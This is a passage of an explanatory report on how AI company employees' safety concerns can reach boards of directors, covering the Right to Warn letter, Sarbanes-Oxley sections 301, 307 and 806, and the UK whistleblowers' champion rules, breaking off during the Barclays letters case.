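# Legal and voluntary routes for employee safety concerns to reach AI company boards

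## What it takes for a concern to reach a board

A company's board of directors is legally responsible for overseeing it. The board appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, so at an AI company it can, in principle, stop a release that the chief executive wants. But an employee who thinks a model is dangerous rarely speaks to a director. The employee tells a manager, and what happens next depends on various statutes and company policies, and on the managers and lawyers who handle the concern. Legislators wrote some of these rules for finance after accounting frauds, while others are new and apply only to AI developers.

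### Directors, executives and who knows what

Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board either manages the company's business itself or directs the people who do. In a large company, the board directs the executives, who run things day to day, and meets periodically to approve plans and budgets and to judge how the executives are doing. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries that publishes corporate governance principles, counts choosing the chief executive, and replacing them when necessary, among a board's key functions.

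Executives can sit on the board too, and the chief executive often does. Because the board has to judge the chief executive, most countries' rules call for independent directors, who are not executives and have no tie to the company that could sway their judgment. The rough British equivalent is "independent non-executive director." Some countries go further and split the board in two, with a supervisory board that has no executives and often includes employee representatives.

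Boards delegate detailed work to committees of a few directors. The most relevant here is the audit committee, which oversees the accounts and the auditors. In US companies listed on a stock exchange, it consists entirely of independent directors. The OECD recommends that the audit committee or an ethics committee offer employees a confidential contact point, which would let them reach directors directly. But the recommendation concerns unethical or illegal behavior that might also compromise the financial statements, and a dangerous model does not obviously fit that description.

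A seat on the board does not by itself tell anyone what is going on in the building. The OECD's principles concede that non-executive directors typically lack the access to information that key managers have. The Economist was blunter in 2001, in a passage about a survey of British boards that Ferreira quotes at the head of a paper: independent directors "depend largely on the chief executive and the company's management for information." Delaware's statute takes this dependence for granted. Section 141(e) fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. Part-time directors could hardly do the job otherwise. Still, a director who reads a reassuring safety summary from management, and honestly believes it, has no reason under this provision to go looking for the engineer who disagrees. (Delaware's courts have developed a separate duty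 of oversight, which pulls the other way.)

One proposed remedy is an internal audit team that works for the directors. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that companies building the most advanced models should have one, as most listed companies already do. The team would check whether the company's risk management works and report to the board, usually through the audit committee. It could also take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett admits that senior management can capture an internal audit team, which would leave the board no better informed than before.

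### From the employee to the directors

*How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) describes a hypothetical case in which an engineer finds a severe safety flaw in a model, but the research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The directors will stop the release only if the engineer notices the flaw and reports it, someone lets the report through, someone investigates, and the directors hear about it and act.

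Noticing a safety problem can be hard. Schuett points out that dangerous capabilities can arise in a model without its developers predicting or detecting them. Knowledge of the problem may also be split between teams, with one running the tests and another setting the release date, so that nobody sees the whole problem.

Many concerns never reach a board because the person who has them keeps quiet. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI) surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries for its *2023 Global Business Ethics Survey Report* (2023). In the median country, 72% of those who had seen misconduct reported it; in the United States, 62% did. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million responses from 98 companies, found that half of the employees who witness misconduct do not report it. The samples are too different for the gap to mean much,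 but it seems fair to say that between a quarter and a half of witnesses stay silent. They have some reason to. ECI found that 46% of people who reported misconduct in the median country, and 53% in the United States, perceived retaliation, meaning harm to their job, pay or standing because they had spoken up. These surveys cover ordinary workplace misconduct. Someone who thinks a model is dangerous often has no broken rule to point to, which probably makes speaking up harder.

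The evidence from AI companies is thinner and mostly anecdotal. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, interviewed current and former staff for its *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* (2025). Many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting channel (a formal way to raise concerns, such as a hotline or web form). One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination." Three people whom OpenAI did dismiss say it punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company says they mishandled sensitive information, according to Huo (2026) in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

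Even if the engineer reports the concern, the channel may not work. In *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes tested the hotlines of nearly 250 firms by inquiring about alleged misconduct, and at one firm in five he ran into an obstacle such as a disconnected phone line or a bounced email. Most firms responded promptly once a report got through, which is evidence that companies don't routinely ignore reports. But a firm can reply promptly to the reporter without any director seeing the report.

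Whether a concern reaches a board depends on screening, the step at which someone decides whether to investigate a report and whether to pass it higher. TheCorporateCounsel.net's *Whistleblowing* (2026) summarizes figures from NAVEX, a company that runs reporting systems, showing that the median organization received a record 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. At that rate a company of 5,000 people would get about 80 reports a year, and presumably very few would be about a dangerous model. Some screening is therefore unavoidable, but who does it can be a problem. In a survey of anti-fraud professionals and internal auditors for ACFE and The IIA's *Building a Best-in-Class Whistleblower Hotline Program*, 36% of organizations with a hotline gave the audit committee a role in overseeing it. Only 14% gave the full board a role, and the same share gave one to the chief executive. One respondent,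 a Canadian fraud examiner who had reviewed many companies' procedures, said that a compliance officer who reports to the chief executive often decides whether a complaint has merit, and can dismiss it without the board knowing that it existed.

Finding someone competent to investigate a concern can be difficult. A human resources department that can handle a harassment complaint may not know how to handle a claim about a model's safeguards, and the people who could judge the claim may all work for the research lead. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, says a good policy should require investigators to be independent of the departments involved and to know enough about AI safety.

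What directors receive, and when, also matters. An American internal auditor in the ACFE and IIA survey described what sounds like a well-run system, in which a working group reviews hotline reports, discusses the statistics with the chief executive and reports to the audit committee every quarter. That is probably fine for expense fraud. But if the engineer's model ships in three weeks, a quarterly report may arrive after the release, and a table of statistics would show the flaw only as one more hotline report.

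Even a fully informed director cannot do much alone. Under the Delaware statute, a board ordinarily acts by majority vote at a meeting with a quorum, so an engineer who confides in one sympathetic director has not yet reached anyone who can stop the release. Boards that know about a problem can still fail to act. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, found that Wells Fargo's board had known about falsified sales numbers for eleven years before the scandal broke in 2016 over accounts that staff had opened without customers' consent.

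### Eight questions for any route

The places where a concern can stall suggest what to ask of any law or policy meant to get it to the board.

1. Who may report? Many people who know about a problem are contractors, or have already left. The criteria in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) include both, along with suppliers and shareholders.
2. About what? The scope may be limited to breaches of law, or extend to breaches of the company's own safety policy, or to any serious danger.
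3. To whom does the report go first? *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal about evaluators who work inside AI companies, starts with a designated senior safety employee and moves to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to government, if the response is inadequate.
4. Who screens it, and does that person answer to the chief executive?
5. When do the directors learn of it, and do they get the substance or a number?
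6. Can the report bypass an executive whom it accuses? Without some such provision, the research lead's boss may be the one deciding whether the research lead did anything wrong.
7. What does the reporter hear back? The Future of Life Institute looks for a written acknowledgment within seven days and an account of the follow-up within three months. Silence leaves the reporter unable to tell a slow investigation from a closed file.
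8. Who enforces the duty? It could be a regulator, or the employee through a lawsuit. For a voluntary policy it may be nobody.

A company may have three separate legal obligations: to provide a channel for reports, to tell its directors what comes through that channel, and not to retaliate against the person who reports. A statute can contain any one of these without the others. If a company has to run a channel but has no duty to inform directors, the compliance officer can close every file without telling the board, and the company has still complied. A ban on retaliation with no required channel might protect an engineer who emails a director, but the engineer has to work out which director to email and hope that an assistant doesn't forward the message to the research lead. If directors must hear of reports but nothing protects the people who make them, the board learns about the first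 concern, but retaliation against that employee may deter others from reporting.

Existing law has had gaps of this kind. The AI Whistleblower Initiative noted in 2025 that American law already barred retaliation against people who report legal violations but did not generally require a dedicated channel. It also noted that the European Union requires channels, but retaliation still happens there. It warned that employees who report a breach of their company's own safety policy may have no protection unless the company has covered such reports in a policy that employees can enforce in court. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, combines all three obligations, though not for every employee or every concern.

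### The "Right to Warn" letter

The demand for a route to AI company boards became public in 2024. That May, according to The Information, OpenAI was criticized for requiring departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity. On June 4, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

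The signatories' second principle, the one that concerns boards, asks each company to set up a "verifiably anonymous process" through which staff, past or present, could take "risk-related concerns" to its directors, to regulators and to a suitable outside body with relevant expertise. Verifiability matters because someone who distrusts the company has little reason to trust its promise of anonymity. The term "risk-related" also matters because, the signatories argued, ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

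The other three principles asked companies to give up agreements that stop staff from criticizing them over risk, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The last request drew the sharpest objection. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, thought it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgment, and that such disclosures could themselves be dangerous. He had a point, because the letter doesn't specify who decides that a process has failed. But the signatories accepted that concerns should go through an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed. The objection also barely applies to the request for a route to the board, since sharing secrets with a company's directors doesn't disclose them to outsiders.

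According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders. This does not establish whether a call to the hotline would reach the committee. The following year, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited the letter and listed a company's board among the possible recipients of whistleblowers' disclosures. Meanwhile, the AI Whistleblower Initiative was asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies so that staff and outsiders could check details like this. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, answered with a cease-and-desist letter.

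## Sarbanes-Oxley: complaints to the audit committee

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which became law in July 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires listed American companies to give employees a way to raise concerns with directors, but only concerns about accounting. Other sections of the Act, on company lawyers and retaliation, cover a somewhat wider range of concerns.

### Enron and WorldCom

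In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice president at the energy company Enron, warned its chairman and chief executive, Kenneth Lay, that she feared the company would "implode in a wave of accounting scandals." Lay, himself part of management, gave the matter to Enron's regular law firm, Vinson & Elkins, which had worked on some of the transactions she complained about. The firm agreed not to second-guess the accountants, and in October it reported that it saw no need for a wider investigation. Enron filed for bankruptcy in December, amid the accounting scandals she had feared.

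Accounting staff at WorldCom, a telecommunications company, had been making false entries on their superiors' instructions since 2000. In June 2002, Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, was close to uncovering the entries when the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. Sullivan was directing the fraud and was also, for most purposes, her boss. Cooper went to the chair of the audit committee. About two weeks later, WorldCom dismissed Sullivan and announced that it had misstated its results by $3.8 billion.

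A letter from Watkins to an independent director probably would not have saved Enron. A Senate subcommittee found in July 2002 that Enron's board had known about and allowed many of the practices that ruined the company, including an arrangement that let the chief financial officer run partnerships doing business with Enron. A route to the board helps only if the directors are willing to act on what they hear. But WorldCom's audit committee did act, and it could have done so more than a year earlier if one of the accountants had called.

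### What section 301 requires

Section 301 of the Act does not bind companies directly. It tells the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to make stock exchanges refuse to list any company whose audit committee lacks certain powers and procedures. The SEC did so in 2003 through Rule 10A-3. Under paragraph (b)(3) of the rule, which appears in the eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, each audit committee must establish procedures for:

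- the "receipt, retention, and treatment of complaints" that the company receives about accounting, internal accounting controls or auditing matters; and
- the "confidential, anonymous submission by employees" of concerns about questionable accounting or auditing matters.

Anyone can make a complaint under the first of these, including a supplier or a former employee. The promise of anonymity in the second covers only employees. An outside contractor who tests models for a listed AI company and learns that it is overstating its revenue can complain, but this rule doesn't require the company to let the contractor do so anonymously.

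The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (2003), which adopted the rule, explains the reasoning. An audit committee depends partly on management for information, but management may have little incentive to report its own questionable practices, and employees who know about them may fear reprisal. Formal procedures should therefore "alert the audit committee to potential problems before they have serious consequences." AI company employees made a similar argument in 2024 for a way to raise concerns about dangerous models with the board.

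The SEC let each audit committee design nearly all of its own complaint procedures. It had received more than 185 comments on its proposals. Some commenters, mostly consultants and other firms that sell related services, along with several representatives of investors, wanted it to prescribe specific procedures, and many of them wanted the same procedures for every company. A larger group wanted flexibility, and the SEC agreed, because a system that suits a multinational with thousands of employees might make no sense for a company with a few dozen.

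A few commenters asked the SEC to limit the rule to employees who work in financial reporting, and the SEC declined. A machine learning engineer who notices that the company is booking a customer's free trial as revenue therefore has the same right as an accountant to use the anonymous channel.

A committee could satisfy the rule by sending every complaint to its chair's inbox the same evening. It could also satisfy it by hiring a vendor to answer the phone, having the general counsel's office read the transcripts, and looking at a summary once a quarter. The rule sets no deadline and does not require that any director read a particular complaint or that anyone reply to the person who made it. If a complaint accuses the general counsel, only the committee's own procedures determine whether the general counsel screens it.

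The audit committee has to set the procedures itself, which is the one real protection here. Management cannot design the screening and tell the directors about it afterward, although the directors can choose to hand the screening back to management.

The rule also lets the audit committee hire its own lawyers and other advisers, for example to investigate a serious complaint. The company must pay them whatever amount the committee decides, and the SEC set no cap. The SEC thought that a committee might need advisers other than those management had hired, especially where management had a conflict of interest. Under such a rule, Enron's audit committee could have given Watkins's memo to a law firm that had no part in the deals. At an AI company, a committee of finance experts could use this power to hire someone who understands model evaluations if a complaint required it.

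The exchange enforces the rule. It must give a company that falls short an opportunity to fix the defect, and can delist one that does not. Securities Law Blog's *Drill Down On NASDAQ Audit Committee Requirements* (2019) notes that a company must notify the exchange promptly once an executive officer becomes aware of material noncompliance. These provisions are much better at ensuring that complaint procedures exist than at ensuring that they work, since an exchange has no obvious way to know that a compliance officer closed a file too soon. The rule does not require companies to publish how many complaints they received, and it gives employees no right to sue if their complaints lead to no action.

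### Only accounting and auditing

An AI company employee's main difficulty with section 301 is its subject matter. Three hypothetical concerns show where the boundary lies.

Suppose first that a company skips a test for dangerous biological capabilities to meet a launch date, and an engineer objects. The accounts are accurate and the auditors have everything they asked for, so the engineer's objection falls outside the rule, even if the model could help someone make a pathogen.

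The engineer might argue that the skipped biosecurity test is a failure of "internal accounting controls." The argument has some basis because US securities law defines these controls to include limits on access to a company's assets, and an AI company's most valuable assets may be its models. The SEC made a similar argument against SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had breached, claiming that its weak cybersecurity was a failure of accounting controls. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York rejected the claim, holding that the term refers to financial accounting. Other judges don't have to follow this trial court's decision, but under its reasoning a skipped biosecurity test is even less likely than weak cybersecurity to count as an accounting failure.

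Now suppose the company has told investors in its prospectus that it tests every model before release. Companies do make such statements. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), Anthropic's filing describes a team that analyzes, before each release, capabilities that could assist cyberattackers. If the engineer in the hypothetical company knows its statement is false, investors may have a claim for fraud. But the falsehood concerns testing, and the financial statements may be correct, so on a literal reading the engineer's complaint still falls outside section 301. An audit committee could write its procedures to cover any misleading statement in a securities filing, and it would be sensible to do so.

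In the third case, one of the company's AI agents has damaged a customer's systems, the company expects to pay for the damage, and managers have kept the incident from the finance department. American accounting standards require a company to record a probable loss that it can reasonably estimate, and to disclose one that is reasonably possible. Hiding the incident is therefore an accounting matter, and an employee can report it anonymously under the audit committee's procedures.

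The channel therefore works best for an AI safety problem after it has caused harm that can be measured in money. It is least suited to a case like the skipped test, where the directors could still prevent the harm. An employee who understands this may try to describe a safety problem as a financial one, and sometimes that will be fair. But the committee may then investigate only the financial question and correct the accounts while the model stays on the market.

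Rule 10A-3 sets a minimum, so a company can run one hotline that accepts every kind of concern. The engineer's report about the skipped test then at least enters the system. But whoever screens reports will probably sort it by category, and the audit committee has no legal duty to have a procedure for that category.

### Lawyers who must report upward

Section 307 takes a different approach and puts the duty on the company's lawyers. It told the SEC to set standards of conduct for lawyers who practice before it. The resulting regulation, Part 205, took effect in August 2003 and works as a ladder:

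1. A lawyer who becomes aware of evidence of a material violation reports it to the company's chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive together.
2. The chief legal officer looks into it. Unless they reasonably conclude that there is no violation, they must take reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately, and they must tell the lawyer the outcome.
3. If the lawyer does not get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, to another committee of independent directors, or to the full board.

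A lawyer who reasonably believes that the first step would be futile can go straight to the directors. A company can also set up a special committee of independent directors to receive such reports in place of the chief legal officer.

This is a stronger link to the board than section 301 provides, because the directors must receive the actual evidence at the third step. It also covers more, since a "material violation" can be a breach of securities law, a breach of fiduciary duty (the legal duty of directors and officers to act in the company's interests) or a "similar" violation of federal or state law. The false statement in the prospectus would qualify if it mattered enough to investors. The skipped test might qualify in an extreme case, for instance if the executives had knowingly abandoned their duty to oversee a grave risk. It is unclear whether breaking a state AI safety law would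 count as "similar."

But the SEC set a high threshold for evidence and worded it as a double negative. The evidence must be credible, and it must be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude from it that a material violation is reasonably likely. That wording leaves a lawyer who wants to avoid a fight with the chief executive a good deal of room to decide that the evidence falls short.

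Materiality also depends on the size of the company. A $50 million liability from an AI incident could be serious for a startup, but its amount alone probably would not make it material to Alphabet, which takes in roughly that much revenue every hour.

The duty also applies only to lawyers who deal with the SEC for the company or advise on what goes into its filings. A lawyer who works with a product team and reviews a model launch may do neither. The lawyers who are covered represent the company, not the engineer, and Part 205 does not require them to keep an employee's name confidential. It allows a lawyer to take evidence to the SEC without the company's consent in certain serious cases, but does not require it. The SEC considered requiring lawyers to resign and report their resignation to it if a board ignored them, but never adopted the idea. Only the SEC can enforce Part 205, and it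 has rarely brought cases.

### Protection against retaliation

When Watkins raised her concerns, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins advised Enron that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers. Section 806 was partly a response to this. It prohibits a listed company from dismissing, demoting, threatening or otherwise discriminating against an employee for reporting conduct that the employee reasonably believes, even if mistakenly, to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or a violation of an SEC rule or of a federal law against defrauding shareholders.

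Employees can report to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor, or anyone at the company with authority to investigate or stop misconduct. An email to the audit committee's chair or a call to the hotline should therefore qualify. Section 806 also covers employees of subsidiaries whose results are included in the listed company's accounts, and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it covers employees of a listed company's private contractors.

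An employee has 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor, and can go to federal court if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of the complaint. A successful claimant gets reinstatement and back pay. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court made these cases somewhat easier to win by holding that employees need not prove that their employer meant to retaliate. They have to show that their report contributed to the employer's action against them. The employer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

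In the law's first three years, employees won only 3.6% of retaliation cases at the first stage and 6.5% of appeals to administrative judges, according to Moberly's *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). These rates suggest that the statutory ban gave little protection to the employees who first relied on it. They are a poor guide to a claim brought today, because some of the early claims were presumably weak and courts have since become more receptive.

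The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers double back pay and allows a longer time to sue than Sarbanes-Oxley does, but the Supreme Court held in 2018 that it protects only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only the directors has to rely on section 806 of the earlier act. This gives employees an incentive to take concerns outside the company, which is odd if the aim is to keep boards informed.

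The three provisions treat the hypothetical concerns differently:

| Concern | Section 301: complaint procedures | Section 307: lawyers' duty to report | Section 806: protection from retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skipped safety test, with no false statement to investors | No | Only in an extreme case | Probably not |
| False claim about testing in a prospectus | Not on a literal reading | Yes, if material | Yes, if the employee's belief is reasonable |
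| Liability from an AI incident, hidden from the accounts | Yes | Yes, if material | Yes, if the employee's belief is reasonable |

The law would protect an engineer who reported a false prospectus to the audit committee, but the committee need not have a procedure for receiving the report.

### Whether the hotlines work

Most of the evidence concerns hotlines in general, because companies seldom separate complaints covered by section 301 from other complaints. The most direct test is still Eugene Soltes's 2020 study, in which he encountered some obstacle to reporting at one firm in five. If listed companies fail at a similar rate, some audit committees have approved procedures that nobody has tested. A firm can easily test its hotline by having a director call it.

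Soltes could test whether a report gets through and whether someone answers, but not whether the firm investigates properly, because there was no real misconduct to find.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stubben and Welch, found that listed US companies with more internal reports later had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. It used records from NAVEX, the hotline provider. In a 2018 summary of the research, which drew on about 1.2 million reports from more than 900 companies, Stubben and Welch reported that a company one standard deviation above the average in its use of the system had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

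The natural explanation is that managers hear about problems early and fix them. Another is that well-run companies get sued less and also have employees who trust the hotline, in which case the hotline itself might contribute little. The study is observational, and controlling for company size or industry can't fully settle which explanation is right. It still counts against the common assumption that many hotline reports are a sign of a badly behaved company. A director at an AI company who sees no safety reports should perhaps be more worried than one who sees thirty.

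Fraud examiners' records show a similar pattern. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 *Report to the Nations* analyzed 1,921 cases of fraud against employers and found that tips had uncovered 43% of them, more than three times as many as any other method. About half of the tips came from employees. The report covers only detected frauds, so it does not measure how many frauds hotlines missed.

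None of these studies tracks complaints from the hotline to the audit committee, though section 301 was meant to ensure that they get there. The evidence also comes overwhelmingly from misconduct such as theft, harassment and false accounts, and a hotline that works well for those may not work for a dispute over a safety test.

### Which AI developers are bound

Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft and Meta have been listed for years, and all three provisions apply to them. Rule 10A-3 also applies to foreign companies with shares on an American exchange, with some allowances for different board structures. It therefore covers Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.

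Anthropic filed its public *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, the SEC declared the registration effective on November 18, and the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day, according to Anthropic (2026). The obligations took effect in stages. Part 205 applies to a company's lawyers from the time it files a registration statement. Section 806 applies once the company must report to the SEC, normally when a new issuer's registration takes effect. Section 301 applies from listing.

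A newly listed company needs complaint procedures from its first day, but it gets extra time to find independent directors for its audit committee. Under Rule 10A-3 (eCFR), all but one of the committee's members may be exempt from the independence tests for 90 days after the registration takes effect, and a minority may be exempt for a year. For Anthropic, these periods end on February 16 and November 18, 2027. In principle, an executive could sit on the committee that receives complaints about executives for that whole year, although a company that uses the exemption has to disclose this and explain whether it harms the committee's independence.

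Anthropic also describes itself as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because its co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the vote on most matters, although a separate trust elects a majority of the board. Nasdaq excuses controlled companies from some governance requirements, such as having a majority of independent directors, but neither Nasdaq nor the SEC's Rule 10A-3 exempts them from the audit committee rules. Nasdaq also requires the audit committee to have a written charter, as Securities Law Blog notes, and the charter must cover the committee's responsibilities under Rule 10A-3, including handling complaints.

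Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which Sharma describes as helping to oversee the safety and security of its models. An engineer worried about a model would presumably want to reach that committee. But section 301 places the duty on the audit committee alone, so any procedure for taking safety complaints to the other committee has to come from a different law or from Anthropic's own policies. The same applies at any listed developer that divides its board's work this way. The division is reasonable, since an accountant who is good at spotting revenue recorded too early may be of little use on biosecurity, but it means the legally required channel leads to the wrong committee for safety complaints.

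xAI, which develops the Grok models, comes under the Act through its owner. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes that SpaceX now owns it, and SpaceX went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX's 90 days have therefore run out, and a majority of its audit committee must be independent. That committee has rockets and satellites to think about as well, so a report from one of xAI's engineers will compete for attention with a great deal else.

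OpenAI is the largest developer outside the system. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI was also taking steps to raise money from ordinary investors when Anthropic made its first, confidential filing, but OpenAI's shares were not trading when Anthropic's debuted in November. Until OpenAI lists, section 301 does not require its audit committee to have a complaint procedure, and section 806 does not protect its staff as employees of a listed company. Part 205 does not cover its lawyers' work for the company until it files a registration statement. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that a nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's commercial company, and that the foundation's safety committee can halt a release. Those directors have more explicit power over a dangerous model than Sarbanes-Oxley gives any audit committee, but the Act does nothing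 to ensure that OpenAI's employees can reach them.

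## The UK whistleblowers' champion in banks and insurers

British banks and insurers must appoint a whistleblowers' champion, usually a non-executive director, who is responsible for the firm's whole system for handling concerns. Sarbanes-Oxley, by contrast, requires audit committees to set up a complaint procedure but does not make any one director answerable if the procedure fails. The British rules do not apply to AI developers, but they have been in force since 2016. A few months after the first took effect, the chief executive of Barclays tried to unmask the author of an anonymous letter to the bank's board, and the case is probably the best public test of what a champion can and cannot do.

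### From the LIBOR scandal to the 2016 rules

Parliament set up its Commission on Banking Standards in July 2012, after it emerged that banks had rigged LIBOR, an interest rate used to set payments on loans and other contracts worldwide. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA 2013) noted in its response to the commission that the scandal followed the 2008 financial crisis and a series of other conduct failures. The commission said in its final report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), that it was shocked at how many people in banks had seen misbehavior and kept quiet.

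The commission wanted a non-executive board member to protect whistleblowers and take responsibility for the bank's whistleblowing regime, according to Pioneers Post's *Sanctions and whistle-blower safety to change banking culture* (2013). It also wanted senior bankers who seriously damaged their banks to face fines, bans or, in the worst cases, prison. Both proposals put responsibility on individuals, and the whistleblowing rules combine them.

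Two regulators wrote the rules. The FCA oversees how financial firms behave, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks and insurers are financially sound. They jointly consulted on the rules in February 2015 and published the final version that October. Firms had to have a champion by March 7, 2016, and the remaining requirements took effect on September 7. During the six months in between, when the Barclays letters arrived, the champion's job included overseeing the firm's preparations.

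### Which firms and which concerns

The FCA's *Whistleblowing in deposit-takers, PRA-designated investment firms and insurers* applies the rules to banks, building societies and credit unions with assets of at least £250 million, and to the large investment firms that the PRA supervises. The rules also cover the Lloyd's insurance market, its managing agents, and insurers subject to Solvency II, a set of rules that exempts the smallest insurers (PRA, 2015). A foreign bank's British branch has a lighter duty. It must tell its UK staff that they can go straight to the regulators and, if the group also owns a British bank, that they can use that bank's internal channel.

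Other financial firms, such as payments companies and small fund managers, can adopt the rules as best practice but do not have to appoint a champion.

The detail is in the FCA's *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*, a chapter of the regulator's handbook. Firms must be able to handle a "reportable concern" from any person, not only from staff. The definition includes:

- anything that could be the subject of a "protected disclosure" under British employment law, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety;
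- a breach of the firm's own policies and procedures; and
- behavior that harms, or is likely to harm, the firm's reputation or finances.

The UK rules cover a far broader range of concerns than the accounting and auditing matters in section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley. If an engineer at a bank learns that colleagues have launched a lending model without the checks the bank's own policy requires, the engineer has a reportable concern even if nobody broke the law and the accounts are accurate.

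The firm must take reasonable measures to prevent retaliation against anyone who raises a reportable concern. But a worker who suffers retaliation can bring a whistleblowing claim in an employment tribunal only if the concern also meets the legal test for a protected disclosure. A concern about a breach of internal policy may not meet that test.

The channel must accept anonymous reports and offer more than one way to report. The firm must keep records of each report and its outcome, train its staff, and give the reporter feedback where "feasible and appropriate." It must also assess concerns and escalate them where appropriate, including to the regulators. When it settles a dispute with a worker, the agreement must make clear that the worker can still make protected disclosures. The firm may not ask the worker to warrant that they have not made one.

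### What the champion answers for

A bank must give the role to a senior manager approved by the regulators. An insurer can appoint a director or a senior manager. The FCA expects the champion to be a non-executive director, but this is non-binding guidance. A firm with no non-executives does not have to recruit one for the purpose.

The champion is responsible for "ensuring and overseeing the integrity, independence and effectiveness" of the firm's whistleblowing policies and procedures, including those meant to prevent retaliation. Under FCA guidance, the champion should have enough authority and independence to do this, and access to information, training and independent legal advice.

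The champion's role is mainly to check that the whistleblowing system works, and the champion does not have to handle day-to-day cases. Someone else can receive, screen and investigate reports, and the champion may never learn the details of a particular one. An employee has no guaranteed right to speak to the champion, and the champion has no special power to stop whatever the employee is worried about.

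The whole board gets a report at least once a year on how well the whistleblowing system is working, and the report must not compromise whistleblowers' confidentiality. Under the PRA's *Whistleblowers’ champion*, the champion is expected to make sure the board receives this report, which should include any employment tribunal cases involving whistleblowers that the firm has lost. The firm decides what else to include. The PRA can ask for a copy.

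A board could comply by reading a short report on training and caseloads once a year. The requirement to escalate concerns "where appropriate" might bring an urgent concern to the directors sooner, but the rules set no deadline and don't specify which concerns must reach the board.

The firm must also tell the FCA promptly about each tribunal case it contested and lost, if the claim was based at least partly on retaliation for a protected disclosure. This gives the regulator an outside check on what the firm tells its board, since a tribunal has heard both sides. But a firm that settles before judgment has nothing to report, so the FCA may never hear about the most embarrassing cases this way.

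### How the Senior Managers Regime makes someone answerable

The Senior Managers Regime took effect for banks on the same day as the requirement to appoint a champion. Before then, regulators trying to punish someone for a bank's failure often found that a committee had made the decision and no individual was responsible. The Bank of England's *BoE response to Final Report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards* describes a remedy in which firms would have to assign key activities and risks to individuals who knew of their responsibilities and had formally accepted them.

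The regulators approve each senior manager. The bank allocates a list of prescribed responsibilities, including whistleblowing, among these managers, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulators can fine the manager responsible for it if they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. They can also act against senior managers who break the personal conduct rules, for instance by failing to act with due skill, care and diligence.

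A whistleblowing champion who took reasonable steps has a defense even if the system fails, so City A.M.'s *If you’ve been appointed whistleblowing champion at work* slightly overstates the risk when it warns new champions that "the buck stops with you." The role still creates a stronger incentive than anything Sarbanes-Oxley gives an audit committee member.

### The Barclays letters

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2018), the formal decision to fine him, gives this sequence for the following summer:

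- **June 21, 2016.** A director received a letter from "John Q. Public," who claimed to represent a long-term shareholder. It raised personal concerns about an executive whom Barclays had recently hired, and about how Staley had dealt with those concerns at a previous employer. Other directors were listed as recipients, but Staley was not. The letter went to the compliance department the same day, and the whistleblowing team later opened a case.
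- **June 23.** Staley, who by now had a copy, told the board that he was confident in the executive. He also emailed the letter to a friend outside the bank.
- **June 24.** A second anonymous letter with similar concerns reached the New York office. Its authors described themselves as Barclays employees.
- **June 28.** Staley asked the bank's security team to identify the author of the first letter.
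- **June 29.** Senior colleagues, including the head of compliance and the general counsel, advised him not to try. He agreed, and the search stopped.
- **July 5.** Staley received the whistleblowers' champion's monthly report, which listed both cases with a brief description.
- **July 8.** Compliance told him that the allegations about the hiring process appeared unsubstantiated and that it would not try to identify the authors in these circumstances. He took this to mean that the first letter no longer counted as whistleblowing.
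- **July 11.** He told the security team that he had clearance, and the search resumed.
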